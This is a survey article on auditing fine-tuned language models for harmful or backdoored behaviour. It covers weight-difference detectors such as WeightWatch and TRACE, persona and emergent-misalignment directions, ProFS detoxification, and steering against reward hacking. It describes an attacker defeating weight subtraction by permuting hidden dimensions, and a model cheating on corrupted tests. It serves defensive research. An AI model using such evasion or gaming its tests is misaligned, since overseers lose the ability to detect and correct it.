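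An auditor also has to work out what each direction means, because a singular vector comes without a label. The researchers ran a million conversations through three public chat models, gave GPT-5.1 ten conversations from each end of every direction, and asked it for a summary of at most ten words. Some summaries matched the models' behavior. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts. But OLMo used emoji more often than Llama (26% versus 6%) despite having fewer such directions, so the number of directions is at best a rough guide to behavior.

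Many directions seemed to mix several functions. Two of the ten conversations sampled from one end of a direction in Llama 3.1 8B were about Chinese politics, and the rest covered programming, Japanese and the First World War. Someone who read only the most extreme conversation might have called it a political direction, but that label would be a bad basis for deleting it.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) approach the labeling problem differently, by training an extra adapter on artificial weight updates with known descriptions. When this adapter is attached to a compatible fine-tuned model, the model describes how fine-tuning changed it. They showed that these descriptions can accurately report hidden behaviors and newly learned knowledge in what they call proof-of-concept settings.

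### Why the original model is needed

WeightWatch also requires the original model's weights, which aren't always public. Whether an auditor could instead decompose the fine-tuned matrices directly depends on how much fine-tuning changes their leading directions, and the evidence conflicts. Yu and colleagues found that the leading singular vectors of pretrained language and vision models mostly stayed in place during fine-tuning. If so, decomposing the fine-tuned matrix would mainly recover what the model had learned in pretraining. However, *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on commonsense questions, its top singular vectors were almost perpendicular to the original ones. The size of the updates may explain some of the disagreement, since Yu and colleagues found that directions moved more when the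 update was large compared with the original weights.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch without the subtraction on the five models trained with reinforcement learning. It still caught every triggered prompt on two of them. On another it flagged 7% of the answers, which is worse than chance given a false positive rate of almost 10%.

An attacker can also undermine the subtraction of the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's by reordering the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions consistently in every matrix. The model's behavior stays the same, but the subtraction then compares unrelated numbers. An auditor could notice this because the difference would be suspiciously large. WeightWatch's developers say it isn't robust to an attacker who knows about it.

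### Scoring the update as a whole

The weights can also be used to judge an entire fine-tuned model without running it. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 LoRA updates for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some came from training on pairs of better and worse answers with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to favor either harmful or unhelpful answers. A simple classifier using features of each update's singular values and vectors distinguished these two kinds perfectly, though the test contained only five updates.

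The direction of the leading singular vectors was far more informative than the size of the update, which mostly reflected training length. But the classifier failed completely on updates that Paul built from steering vectors instead of training, rating all of them as healthier than any harmful update in its training data. That test is hard to interpret because the models with these updates produced only incoherent text.

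Paul also found that activations identified the training goal equally well, but their directions had a cosine similarity of at most 0.098 with the left singular vectors of the updates. Paul concludes that weights and activations offer independent evidence. The comparison probably doesn't support this, because the updates changed only the query and value matrices, which write inside the attention mechanism and not to the residual stream. Their left singular vectors belong to a different space from the activations, so we should expect a low similarity whether or not the two are related.

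Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, ran a much larger study. Their method, TRACE, compares an unknown update with updates from models whose training data are known. They first fine-tune up to 16 copies of the original model on harmful answers, 16 on refusals of harmful requests, and 16 on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and code. Each update becomes one long vector. Averaging the harmful ones gives $\mu_H$, and averaging the other two groups with equal weight gives $\mu_N$. TRACE then finds the mixture of the two that comes closest to the unknown update:

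$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_H\,\mu_H + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_H}{\gamma_H + \gamma_N}$$

where neither coefficient may be negative. If the best fit is $0.3\,\mu_H + 0.6\,\mu_N$, the score $s_H$ is one third. This doesn't mean that a third of the training examples were harmful, but the score should rise with the harmful share.

Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 100 examples, testing 19 different shares of harmful examples with ten runs for each. The score rose consistently with the harmful share, with a rank correlation of 0.986 to 0.992, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

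The TRACE score depends on how training taught the model to respond to harmful prompts, not just on its exposure to harmful subjects. The researchers trained pairs of models on identical prompts in the same order, changing only whether the answers to harmful prompts complied or refused. The models trained to comply scored clearly higher.

They measured detection with AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The baselines included the size of the update, singular-value statistics based on Paul's work, an adaptation of WeightWatch, and CANARY, which measures how the model's activations changed on 30 fixed prompts. The table gives the AUC for telling models with some harmful training data from models with none:

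| Method | 1% harmful | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.718 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Size of update | 0.500 | 0.605 | 0.665 | 0.963 |
| Singular-value statistics | 0.553 | 0.570 | 0.540 | 0.828 |
| Adapted WeightWatch | 0.471 | 0.484 | 0.534 | 0.810 |
| CANARY | 0.548 | 0.650 | 0.768 | 0.735 |

At 1%, a set of 100 examples contains one harmful example, which training repeated about 16 times. TRACE also perfectly separated the models trained on data with 5% harmful examples when tested on Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

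The results are strong evidence for TRACE, but its lead over the other methods is probably smaller than it looks. Bao and colleagues tested modified versions of those methods, so the results are only weak evidence against the originals. The LoRA updates changed only the query and value matrices, not the ones WeightWatch normally examines, so Bao and colleagues had to apply its decomposition to different matrices. They also left out its monitoring of activations. Their version of Paul's method used five statistics for each of two matrices in one layer, and it left out the direction features, which Paul had found the most useful.

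TRACE also lacks WeightWatch's main advantage, because it needs reference models trained on the bad behavior. On backdoored models, its AUC was 0.232, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding 24 backdoored reference models for each base model raised the AUC to 0.721. A developer who doesn't know what kind of harm to expect can't build the right reference models.

### From detection to prevention

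A good detector can alert a developer to an undesirable behavior, but it doesn't remove the behavior from the model. Blocking the requests that WeightWatch flags leaves the behavior in the weights, as does steering a finished model. Rejecting a model because of its TRACE score discards the behavior, but also anything useful the model learned.

Neither method directly identifies what to block during the next training run. The top singular directions of an update can be computed only after training, and they may carry the wanted task along with the unwanted behavior. TRACE's harmful average is available in advance, but blocking it would work only if new harmful updates pointed in the same direction. Bao and colleagues compared the harmful direction (the harmful average minus the harmless one) for LoRA with the one for full fine-tuning. The cosine similarity was below 0.01 in three of four models,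 although the scores still ranked models well across the two types of fine-tuning. A separate question is whether harmful updates occupy a subspace of their own that training could avoid.

A developer could instead score the model at intervals during training and stop when the score climbs. Bao and colleagues ran a small test of this with six training runs of 10,000 examples each, 5% of them harmful. At five points in each run, they measured the score and the success rate of jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both generally rose over training, but they were positively correlated within only four of the six runs, with a median correlation of about 0.4. The score is therefore a fairly weak guide to when the harmful behavior appears, although it is very good at detecting that the data contained harmful examples.

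## How are behavior directions found in activations, and how widely do they hold?

If researchers can describe a behavior that worries them, they can compute its direction from the original model before training. This makes activation methods attractive for prevention, but it helps only if a direction found in one setting also works in another.

### Subtracting one average from another

The usual recipe is a difference of means. Grant and colleagues prompt a language model to answer questions as an evil character would, and a judge model discards any answers that don't come out evil. They collect answers showing the opposite of the trait in the same way. The model they want to study then reads both sets, and they average its residual stream over the answer tokens at each layer:

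$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

For a character trait such as evil, the result is called a persona vector, and there is one for each layer.

Suppose the stream held only three numbers, averaging $(5, 2, 7)$ on evil answers and $(1, 2, 6)$ on kind ones. The difference is $(4, 0, 1)$. Subtracting cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the second number, but any other consistent difference remains. If the evil answers are usually shorter, the third number might reflect length rather than evil.

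The direction found for a behavior depends on the examples used to build it. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built up to five directions for each of 388 traits, each from a different pair of characters at opposite ends of the trait. Directions for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions from different traits. Most of the agreement must come from the trait, but the choice of characters clearly matters too.

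Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied the recipe to snapshots of OLMo-3-7B from pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Usable directions appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, although the humor direction took much longer to appear than the evil one. The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining but could still steer the finished chat model, so quite different directions can produce the same trait.

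The researchers also compared three ways of prompting for evil: a character description, a dialogue and a story. All three produced directions that raised the judge's evil score, by 10 to 13 points out of 100 on average, but they brought out different aspects of the trait.

Haseeb and Tahir applied the same method to a model that was already misaligned, which gives a direction closer to what fine-tuning produced. But a developer can do this only after some model has learned the bad behavior.

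### The same words from a different speaker

Nadaf uses a stricter method, contrastive teacher forcing, which removes differences in what the answers say. "Teacher forcing" means that the model reads a supplied text instead of writing its own. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answers the question under a neutral instruction.
2. The model reads that answer after an instruction describing the speaker as "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance".
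3. It reads the same answer again after an instruction describing the speaker as careful and helpful.
4. Nadaf averages the residual stream over the answer tokens in each reading and subtracts the careful average from the reckless one.

The answer tokens are identical in both readings, so the difference can't come from the answer's content, style or length. It could still reflect the wording and length of the two instructions. A model might also represent a reckless speaker without behaving like one. To test whether the directions affect behavior, Nadaf added them to the original model's activations. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% at the highest strength in the planned range, where nearly all answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

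Nadaf repeated the procedure with 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. With 24 layers per question, this gave 288 difference vectors per domain. Singular value decomposition reduced them to the four leading directions, which span a rank-4 subspace of the 5,120-dimensional stream. To compare two domains, let the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ be the four perpendicular unit directions for each one. Their overlap is

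$$\Omega = \frac{1}{4}\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. If you pick a random vector of length 1 in one subspace and project it onto the other, $\Omega$ is the average squared length that remains. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The overlap averaged 0.513 across the six pairs of domains and ranged from 0.479 to 0.545. Two random subspaces would overlap by $4/5120$, or 0.00078. So before any harmful fine-tuning, the model had a way of representing a reckless speaker that was partly shared between code and advice.

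The comparison with random subspaces makes the result look stronger than it is, because almost any real contrast would beat that baseline. The subspaces overlapped by 0.455 when Nadaf varied the topic instead of the speaker's character, and by 0.801 when the instructions varied writing style, such as formal or casual.

To better test whether the persona directions are just style directions, Nadaf merged the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each kind of contrast. The persona subspace overlapped with the style subspace by 0.182 and with the topic subspace by 0.097, compared with 0.0016 expected by chance. About 82% of the persona subspace therefore lies outside the style subspace, although a different set of style prompts might have captured more of it.

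The persona directions also had a mean cosine similarity of 0.565 with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, at the three layers measured. Nadaf extracted all the directions from a chat-trained model, so the subspace could have formed in either pretraining or chat training. The OLMo results make pretraining plausible, but they come from a different model and method.

### Do harmful datasets share one direction?

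If training on any harmful data moved a model along the same direction, a developer could find that direction once and block it in every training run. The evidence for such a shared direction comes mostly from models trained on bad advice. Nadaf describes a 2025 study in which Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on different harmful datasets and found cosine similarities above 0.8 between the resulting directions in nearly every layer. Removing one model's direction from the activations of two others eliminated 90% of the misalignment in one and 78% in the other.

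Nadaf also measured how fine-tuning had shifted the activations of three public models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. Their shifts scored 0.90 on a similarity index, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Random adapters are a weak control because all three datasets consist of advice, which could itself make the shifts similar. Adapters trained on good advice would show how much of the similarity comes from the advice being harmful.

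Haseeb and Tahir found that the same three kinds of data affect some of the same attention heads. They ranked 368 heads in each of three 3-billion-parameter models by how much each head moved activations along that model's behavior direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the top five with the original model's versions cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports model, while replacing random heads made little difference. Replacing the top five had a much smaller effect on the medical model.

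They then transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. The transplants reproduced 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence of a common mechanism, though the test used only nine prompts, and the medical model had written all the answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the agreement depends on the format of the data. They compared directions from models trained on advice with directions from models trained on code. They also rewrote some datasets as code without changing their content, so that a question about favorite music became a request for a function that returns the answer. The table gives the average cosine similarities:

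| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unusual aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

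The aesthetic preferences are odd but harmless, such as a fondness for badly tuned recorders. Their direction was still closer to the direction for harmful medical advice than the direction for the same advice written as code was. The first two directions must therefore be similar at least partly because of their conversational format.

Removing the wrong direction can also increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction from the activations lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This was a single test without a random direction for comparison, so it doesn't show how often a mismatched direction would increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found that a direction from another dataset did not remove misalignment.

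Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to test prompts that were closer to the training data. They measured closeness as the distance, in the original model, between a test prompt's activation and the average activation for the training prompts. The rank correlation between this distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but only −0.08 when they instructed four original models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them. They therefore reject the idea that the fine-tuned models acquire a general evil persona.

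The values behind that average range from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and the Olmo figure is about the same as for the fine-tuned version. The effect of distance is also compatible with a shared direction, because a weight update shifts activations further on inputs that resemble the training inputs even if every shift points the same way. The low cosine similarities and the failed removal are better evidence against one universal direction.

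These results don't contradict the subspace Nadaf found by telling the original model who was speaking. A model can represent a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor in similar ways even if not every harmful dataset trains it to act like a reckless person.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use in jailbreaks. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers.

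In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful domains. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned.

Models can learn unwanted behaviors from harmless training data. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on advice that was appropriate in context, such as keeping research data. The models then gave similar advice where it was inappropriate, such as keeping an app's sensitive user data. The behavior directions for privacy, gender equality and physical safety were nearly perpendicular to each other. A defense built around one "evil" direction would probably miss this phenomenon, which differs from emergent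 misalignment.

Evidence that different model families share directions is weaker still. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mapped directions between four families and found that steering with them changed behavior, but random and perpendicular directions had comparable effects. The transferred directions themselves therefore probably didn't cause the change.

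### Why high cosine similarity can be misleading

Activations tend to cluster in a few directions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) randomly sampled 2,000 vectors from GPT-2 and found an average cosine similarity of 0.997. Taking the difference between the mean activations of two sets of text cancels any offset the sets share. But activations also vary far more along some directions than others, and these high-variance directions can dominate the difference between almost any two sets.

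Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The directions $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which looks like near-perfect agreement. If we divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, they become $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular. This rescaling is called whitening. The general formula, as *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) gives it, uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the model's activations:

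$$\cos_w(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b}{\sqrt{(a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a)(b^\top \Sigma^{-1} b)}}$$

When Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from Qwen2.5-32B models trained on four harmful datasets, whitening reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. After whitening, the most similar pair was insecure code and medical advice, at 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Repeating the insecure-code training with different random seeds gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise can't explain the low similarities between datasets. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the datasets share part of a subspace, not a single axis.

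This doesn't fully settle the dispute, because code and medical advice were the closest pair in this study but had almost no similarity in Li and colleagues' Olmo model. The two studies also used different models and measures.

Whitening is also only one way to choose the scale. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows that a change of coordinates can alter cosine similarities without changing the network's function. For prevention, it is more useful to test whether a direction from one dataset changes the behavior of a model trained on another dataset more than a random direction does.

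### Choosing a direction before training

A developer who wants to block or steer along a direction during training has to choose it in advance, and the wrong choice may give little protection. Grant and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning evil by steering with a sycophancy vector during training. The model still showed 95% as much evil as it did without a defense, barely less than the 98% with a random vector.

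A developer can describe the unwanted trait and extract its direction from the original model. This takes little compute and no harmful fine-tuning, but the developer must guess what the model will learn from the data. Guessing is fairly easy when the data is openly harmful medical advice and much harder when it is code with hidden security holes. A subspace built from several domains, like Nadaf's, allows for some error in the guess, and blocking it throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment in that model.

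The other option is a trial run, in which the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model, checks it for bad behavior, extracts a direction from its answers, and starts again from the original model. The direction should then match the data well, judging by the similarity between random seeds. But this means training at least twice, and it works only if the tests uncover the behavior.

Li and colleagues' distance measure could help with those tests, although it can't identify which direction to block. It requires only the original model and the training prompts, so a developer can identify before training which test prompts are closest to the data and check those most thoroughly.

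## Can a behavior be removed after training?

A developer who finds an unwanted behavior in a finished model can edit the weights or correct the activations whenever the model runs. Both approaches can make the behavior much rarer. Keeping the model's other abilities intact is harder, and so is keeping the behavior from returning the next time someone fine-tunes the model. The developer also has to locate the behavior within the model, unless training has confined it to parameters set aside for later deletion.

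### Subtracting a task vector

One simple weight edit is to train a copy of the model to behave badly and subtract the copy's task vector from the original weights. Ilharco and colleagues tried this in 2022 on GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned it on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. After the subtraction, 0.8% of the edited model's 1,000 outputs were toxic. Its perplexity on encyclopedia text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

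Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither the share of toxic outputs nor the perplexity, so the direction of the edit mattered. Fine-tuning on harmless comments worked less well than the edit, leaving 1.8% of outputs toxic and raising perplexity to 17.2. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict toxic comments badly, eliminated the toxic outputs but made the model useless by pushing perplexity above ten billion.

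However, perplexity is a fairly easy test to pass. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain subtraction lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and multilingual questions from 35.9 to 31.5. Subtraction also did little to reduce implicit hate speech, lowering the toxicity score on the ToxiGen benchmark only from 79.1 to 73.1.

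Damirchi and colleagues attribute the damage to what the toxic task vector shares with other task vectors. Fine-tuning on toxic text also changes things that fine-tuning on almost any text would change, and subtracting the whole vector reverses those changes too. Their method tries to subtract only the part that is unique to toxicity:

1. Collect the toxic update and the updates from seven unrelated fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and instructions.
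2. For each update, compute the left singular vectors $U_i$ and form $P_i = U_i U_i^\top$. Multiplying by $P_i$ keeps only the output directions that the update can write.
3. Multiply the projections for different updates together. A direction that all of them write passes through almost unchanged, while a direction that only one of them writes shrinks.
4. Treat directions with an eigenvalue above 0.85 as shared. Remove them from the toxic update and subtract what remains from the original model.

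For two updates, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between a direction in one and its closest match in the other. With a cutoff of 0.85, directions therefore count as shared if they are within about 23 degrees of each other.

Subtracting only the unique part reduced the ToxiGen score to 32.1, while the average on the other tests stayed at 34.2 or 34.7, depending on which toxic dataset the update came from. The effect on abilities varied with the number of unrelated models. Abilities suffered most when the researchers used only two updates to isolate the toxic part, and least when they used all of them.

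This clearly improves on plain subtraction, but it has two limits as a way to repair a fine-tuned model. It needs a separate update from a model trained on the bad behavior, so it can't split a single update into a wanted task and an unwanted side effect. It also works only if each update writes to a small part of the output space, as a LoRA update does. If an update can write to every direction, $P_i$ is the identity matrix and restricts nothing.

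### ProFS: finding in activations, editing in weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduced a method that needs no badly behaved copy of the model. Projection Filter for Subspaces, or ProFS, finds a behavior in the activations and then edits it out of the weights. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on pairs of sentences, one toxic and one harmless, and record an activation vector for each sentence at each of the upper layers. Subtract the harmless activations from the toxic ones to get a matrix $T_0 = X^+ - X^-$ with one row per pair.
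2. Average the harmless activations to get a vector $\mu$, and remove that direction from every row: $T = T_0\,(I - \mu\mu^\top / \lVert\mu\rVert^2)$. This is the centering step.
3. Apply SVD to $T$ and keep the leading right singular vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$. Because each row of $T$ is a difference between activations, these are the directions in activation space along which the pairs differ most.
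4. Project those directions out of the last matrix of each upper layer's MLP: $W \leftarrow (I - \sum_i v_i v_i^\top)\,W$.

The last step folds a projection into the weights, as Glass and colleagues did, but it uses several directions and changes only the MLPs, so the attention matrices can still produce output along the toxic directions.

The method fails without centering. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first tracking common words such as "the" and "and", and the second tracking toxicity. Two sentence pairs might give the differences $(6, 4)$ and $(-6, 4)$. The first number is larger in magnitude, so SVD would return it as the leading direction, and the edit would remove the model's handling of common words. Centering sets the first number to zero, leaving $(0, 4)$ twice, and SVD then returns the toxicity direction.

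The result was similar in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. Without centering, the edit cut average toxicity from 48.0% to 9.9%, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. With centering, toxicity fell to 26.8% and perplexity rose only to 32.5.

The number of directions removed also matters. Uppaal and colleagues looked up the words most associated with each direction in GPT-2. The first two directions gave mostly swear words, while the third and fourth gave words about topics such as nations and globalization. They removed only the first two in GPT-2, but removed ten in models with 6 to 7 billion parameters.

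Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer the harmless sentence in each pair. It reduced GPT-2's toxicity to 36.4% using 2,000 pairs, whereas ProFS used 500. The two methods are related. In a simplified one-layer model, the first DPO gradient is also a difference between terms built from toxic and harmless activations, averaged over the pairs. In GPT-2 itself, the first DPO gradients overlapped with the ProFS subspace far more than random matrices did.

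DPO is sensitive to labeling mistakes because it averages over pairs, so a pair with swapped labels cancels a correct one. Swapping the labels in ProFS turns $(6, 4)$ into $(-6, -4)$, which lies on the same line, so SVD finds the same direction. Mislabeling half of the pairs had almost no effect. But this also means ProFS removes whatever separates the two sets of sentences, regardless of which set is toxic. If the toxic sentences were also consistently more informal, for example, the edit would probably remove some informality too.

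### How well ProFS holds up

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 papers on ways to control a model without training, and only ProFS edited the model's parameters. The study left it out of its experiments because the method mainly targets toxic text. Two other studies tested ProFS against newer methods.

*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) argues that finding a separate subspace in every layer makes ProFS vulnerable to noise. In Qwen3-0.6B, the leading direction at layers 21 and 22 favored swear words, but at the final layer it favored words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting". ProFS skips the early layers but edits the last ones, so some of its projections may remove harmless directions.

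GLOSS gathers candidate directions from all layers and ranks them by how many swear words from a list they favor. It combines the best ones into a single subspace and removes it from every MLP. In tests on six models, GLOSS produced less toxic text than ProFS. Both methods clearly beat fine-tuning on safe answers and DPO, although they used less data.

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a toxic subspace from the final layer's activations while the model runs. Adding this to existing detoxification methods, including ProFS, reduced toxicity by a further 8% to 20%. ProFS evidently leaves some toxicity that a later projection can remove.

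Singh and colleagues argue that editing activations is safer than editing weights because it allows a smaller range of changes. But their projection is linear, so a developer could fold it into the matrix that turns the last activation into scores for the next word and get the same behavior. The advantage they describe comes from restricting the edit to a few directions, which is also possible when editing weights.

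Projecting out the subspace probably works largely by making certain words harder to produce. The method finds the subspace using gradients that measure how the probability of a toxic word changes with the final activation. For a linear output layer, each gradient is the toxic word's output vector minus the average output vector of the words the model predicted.

Success at detoxification is only weak evidence that the same edits would remove emergent misalignment. The toxicity tests prompt a model to continue a text and run a classifier on the next 10 or 20 tokens. Swear words are unusually easy to edit out and easy for a classifier to detect, but harmful medical advice can be fluent and polite. Nadaf, for example, had little success editing a persona subspace out of a finished model.

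### Do edits survive more fine-tuning?

An edit that works today may not work after a customer fine-tunes the model. That happened to the refusal edits of Glass and colleagues, where supervised fine-tuning brought most of the refusals back. They also trained the edited models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers and a second model, trained on human preferences, scores them. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused:

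| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the edit lowered refusals by 89 points and supervised fine-tuning then brought back 55 of them, so the edit lost 62% of its effect. Across the five models, the edit lost an average of 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF.

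The two kinds of training used different data and settings, and Glass and colleagues decline to compare them formally, so these figures don't show that RLHF is gentler in general. A plausible reason for the gap is that supervised fine-tuning gives the model complete refusals to copy. In RLHF the model learns only from answers it writes itself, and an edited model that almost never refuses produces few refusals for the scoring model to reward.

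The researchers ran the same test on an edit that shortens answers. The edit cut the average length from 108 tokens to 61. The average stayed about the same after RLHF, at 59, and rose to 69 after supervised fine-tuning. The training data contained few examples that pushed directly against short answers, so this result fits the idea that an edit erodes when the new data opposes it. But results varied by model. All three Llama models kept the full effect, while Qwen lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it, so anyone relying on such an edit would have to retest each model after fine-tuning.

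### How a behavior returns by another route

On average, fine-tuning restored only 0.4% of the strength with which the edited matrices had written the behavior direction $d$, and 1.0% in the supervised runs where refusals returned. Fine-tuning therefore did not bring the refusals back by repairing the edited weights.

Gradient descent starts from the current weights and lowers the loss on the new examples. Many different weight changes can produce a refusal, so there is no reason to expect further training to restore the old weights.

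One possible workaround, as in the earlier toy example, is for a layer to learn to write along a different direction that later layers convert into the behavior.

Duan and colleagues found a simpler version of this problem that occurs without retraining. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors, and the weights can be negative. They switched off the 500 vectors that most resembled a toxic direction, but toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining vectors can still combine to produce the toxic direction. For example, if that direction is $(1, 0)$ and we delete the one vector that points along it, an MLP that also stores $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ can still produce $(1, 1) - (0, 1) = (1, 0)$. Projecting the toxic direction out of every stored vector turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$, so no combination can produce $(1, 0)$. This is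 why ProFS and GLOSS remove subspaces instead of individual vectors. Fine-tuning can still restore the behavior through a direction outside the subspace.

Refusals may also pass through the original direction, $d$, but be triggered by different inputs. Glass and colleagues found that the fine-tuning updates were 2.9 times as large along $d$ as along random directions, but the new pattern of inputs that made the matrices write $d$ had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the old one. They take this as evidence that the model worked around the edit. These results don't rule out that refusals still pass through $d$, because a small update can have a large effect if it responds to the right inputs.

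Removing $d$ from the activations of the retrained models would distinguish these routes. If the refusals then disappeared, that would show they still depended on $d$. Glass and colleagues did not run that test, and they present the workaround as an inference. For SOLAR, some of the returning refusals may be newly learned, since the same fine-tuning raised refusals from 60% to 79% in the unedited model.

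### Correcting activations while the model runs

Run-time steering avoids part of this problem, because a developer can compute a new direction after each round of fine-tuning. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used steering against reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing special answers for the faulty tests. The model could run tools and take up to 120 turns.

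To find a direction, they used transcripts in which a judge model had labeled the sentences where Qwen decided to cheat and those where it declined to. They averaged the activations for each kind of sentence, subtracted the average for the rest of the same transcript, and took the difference between the two results. This gave a unit vector $u$ that points toward hacking.

They then intervened at layer 35 while the model reasoned, either with ordinary steering away from hacking or with activation capping, which acts only when the activation's component along $u$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

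$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; u \cdot h - \tau)\,u$$

With a threshold of −8, capping lowers a token's component from −3 to −8 but leaves a component of −10 unchanged. Capping should therefore disturb ordinary reasoning less than adding a vector at every token.

The table gives some of the results. Each rate comes from 60 runs, two on each of 30 tasks, and the last column covers the same tasks with correct tests:

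| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Capping at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Capping at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Adding −6 times the direction | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Adding an optimized vector | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Gradient descent adjusted the optimized vector to make honest statements more likely and cheating statements less likely. The vector's 82% score on normal tasks was one of the two highest among 21 settings, so it is probably luck rather than a real gain in ability.

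The reduction in cheating is large enough to be convincing for this model. The evidence that steering has no downside is weaker, because with 60 runs the 90% confidence interval for the original 75% is 65% to 83%. The test also shows no clear advantage for capping over plain addition. The direction isn't purely about honesty, since declining to cheat usually comes just before the model submits its work. Meek and colleagues acknowledge that steering away from hacking also makes the model more likely to finish.

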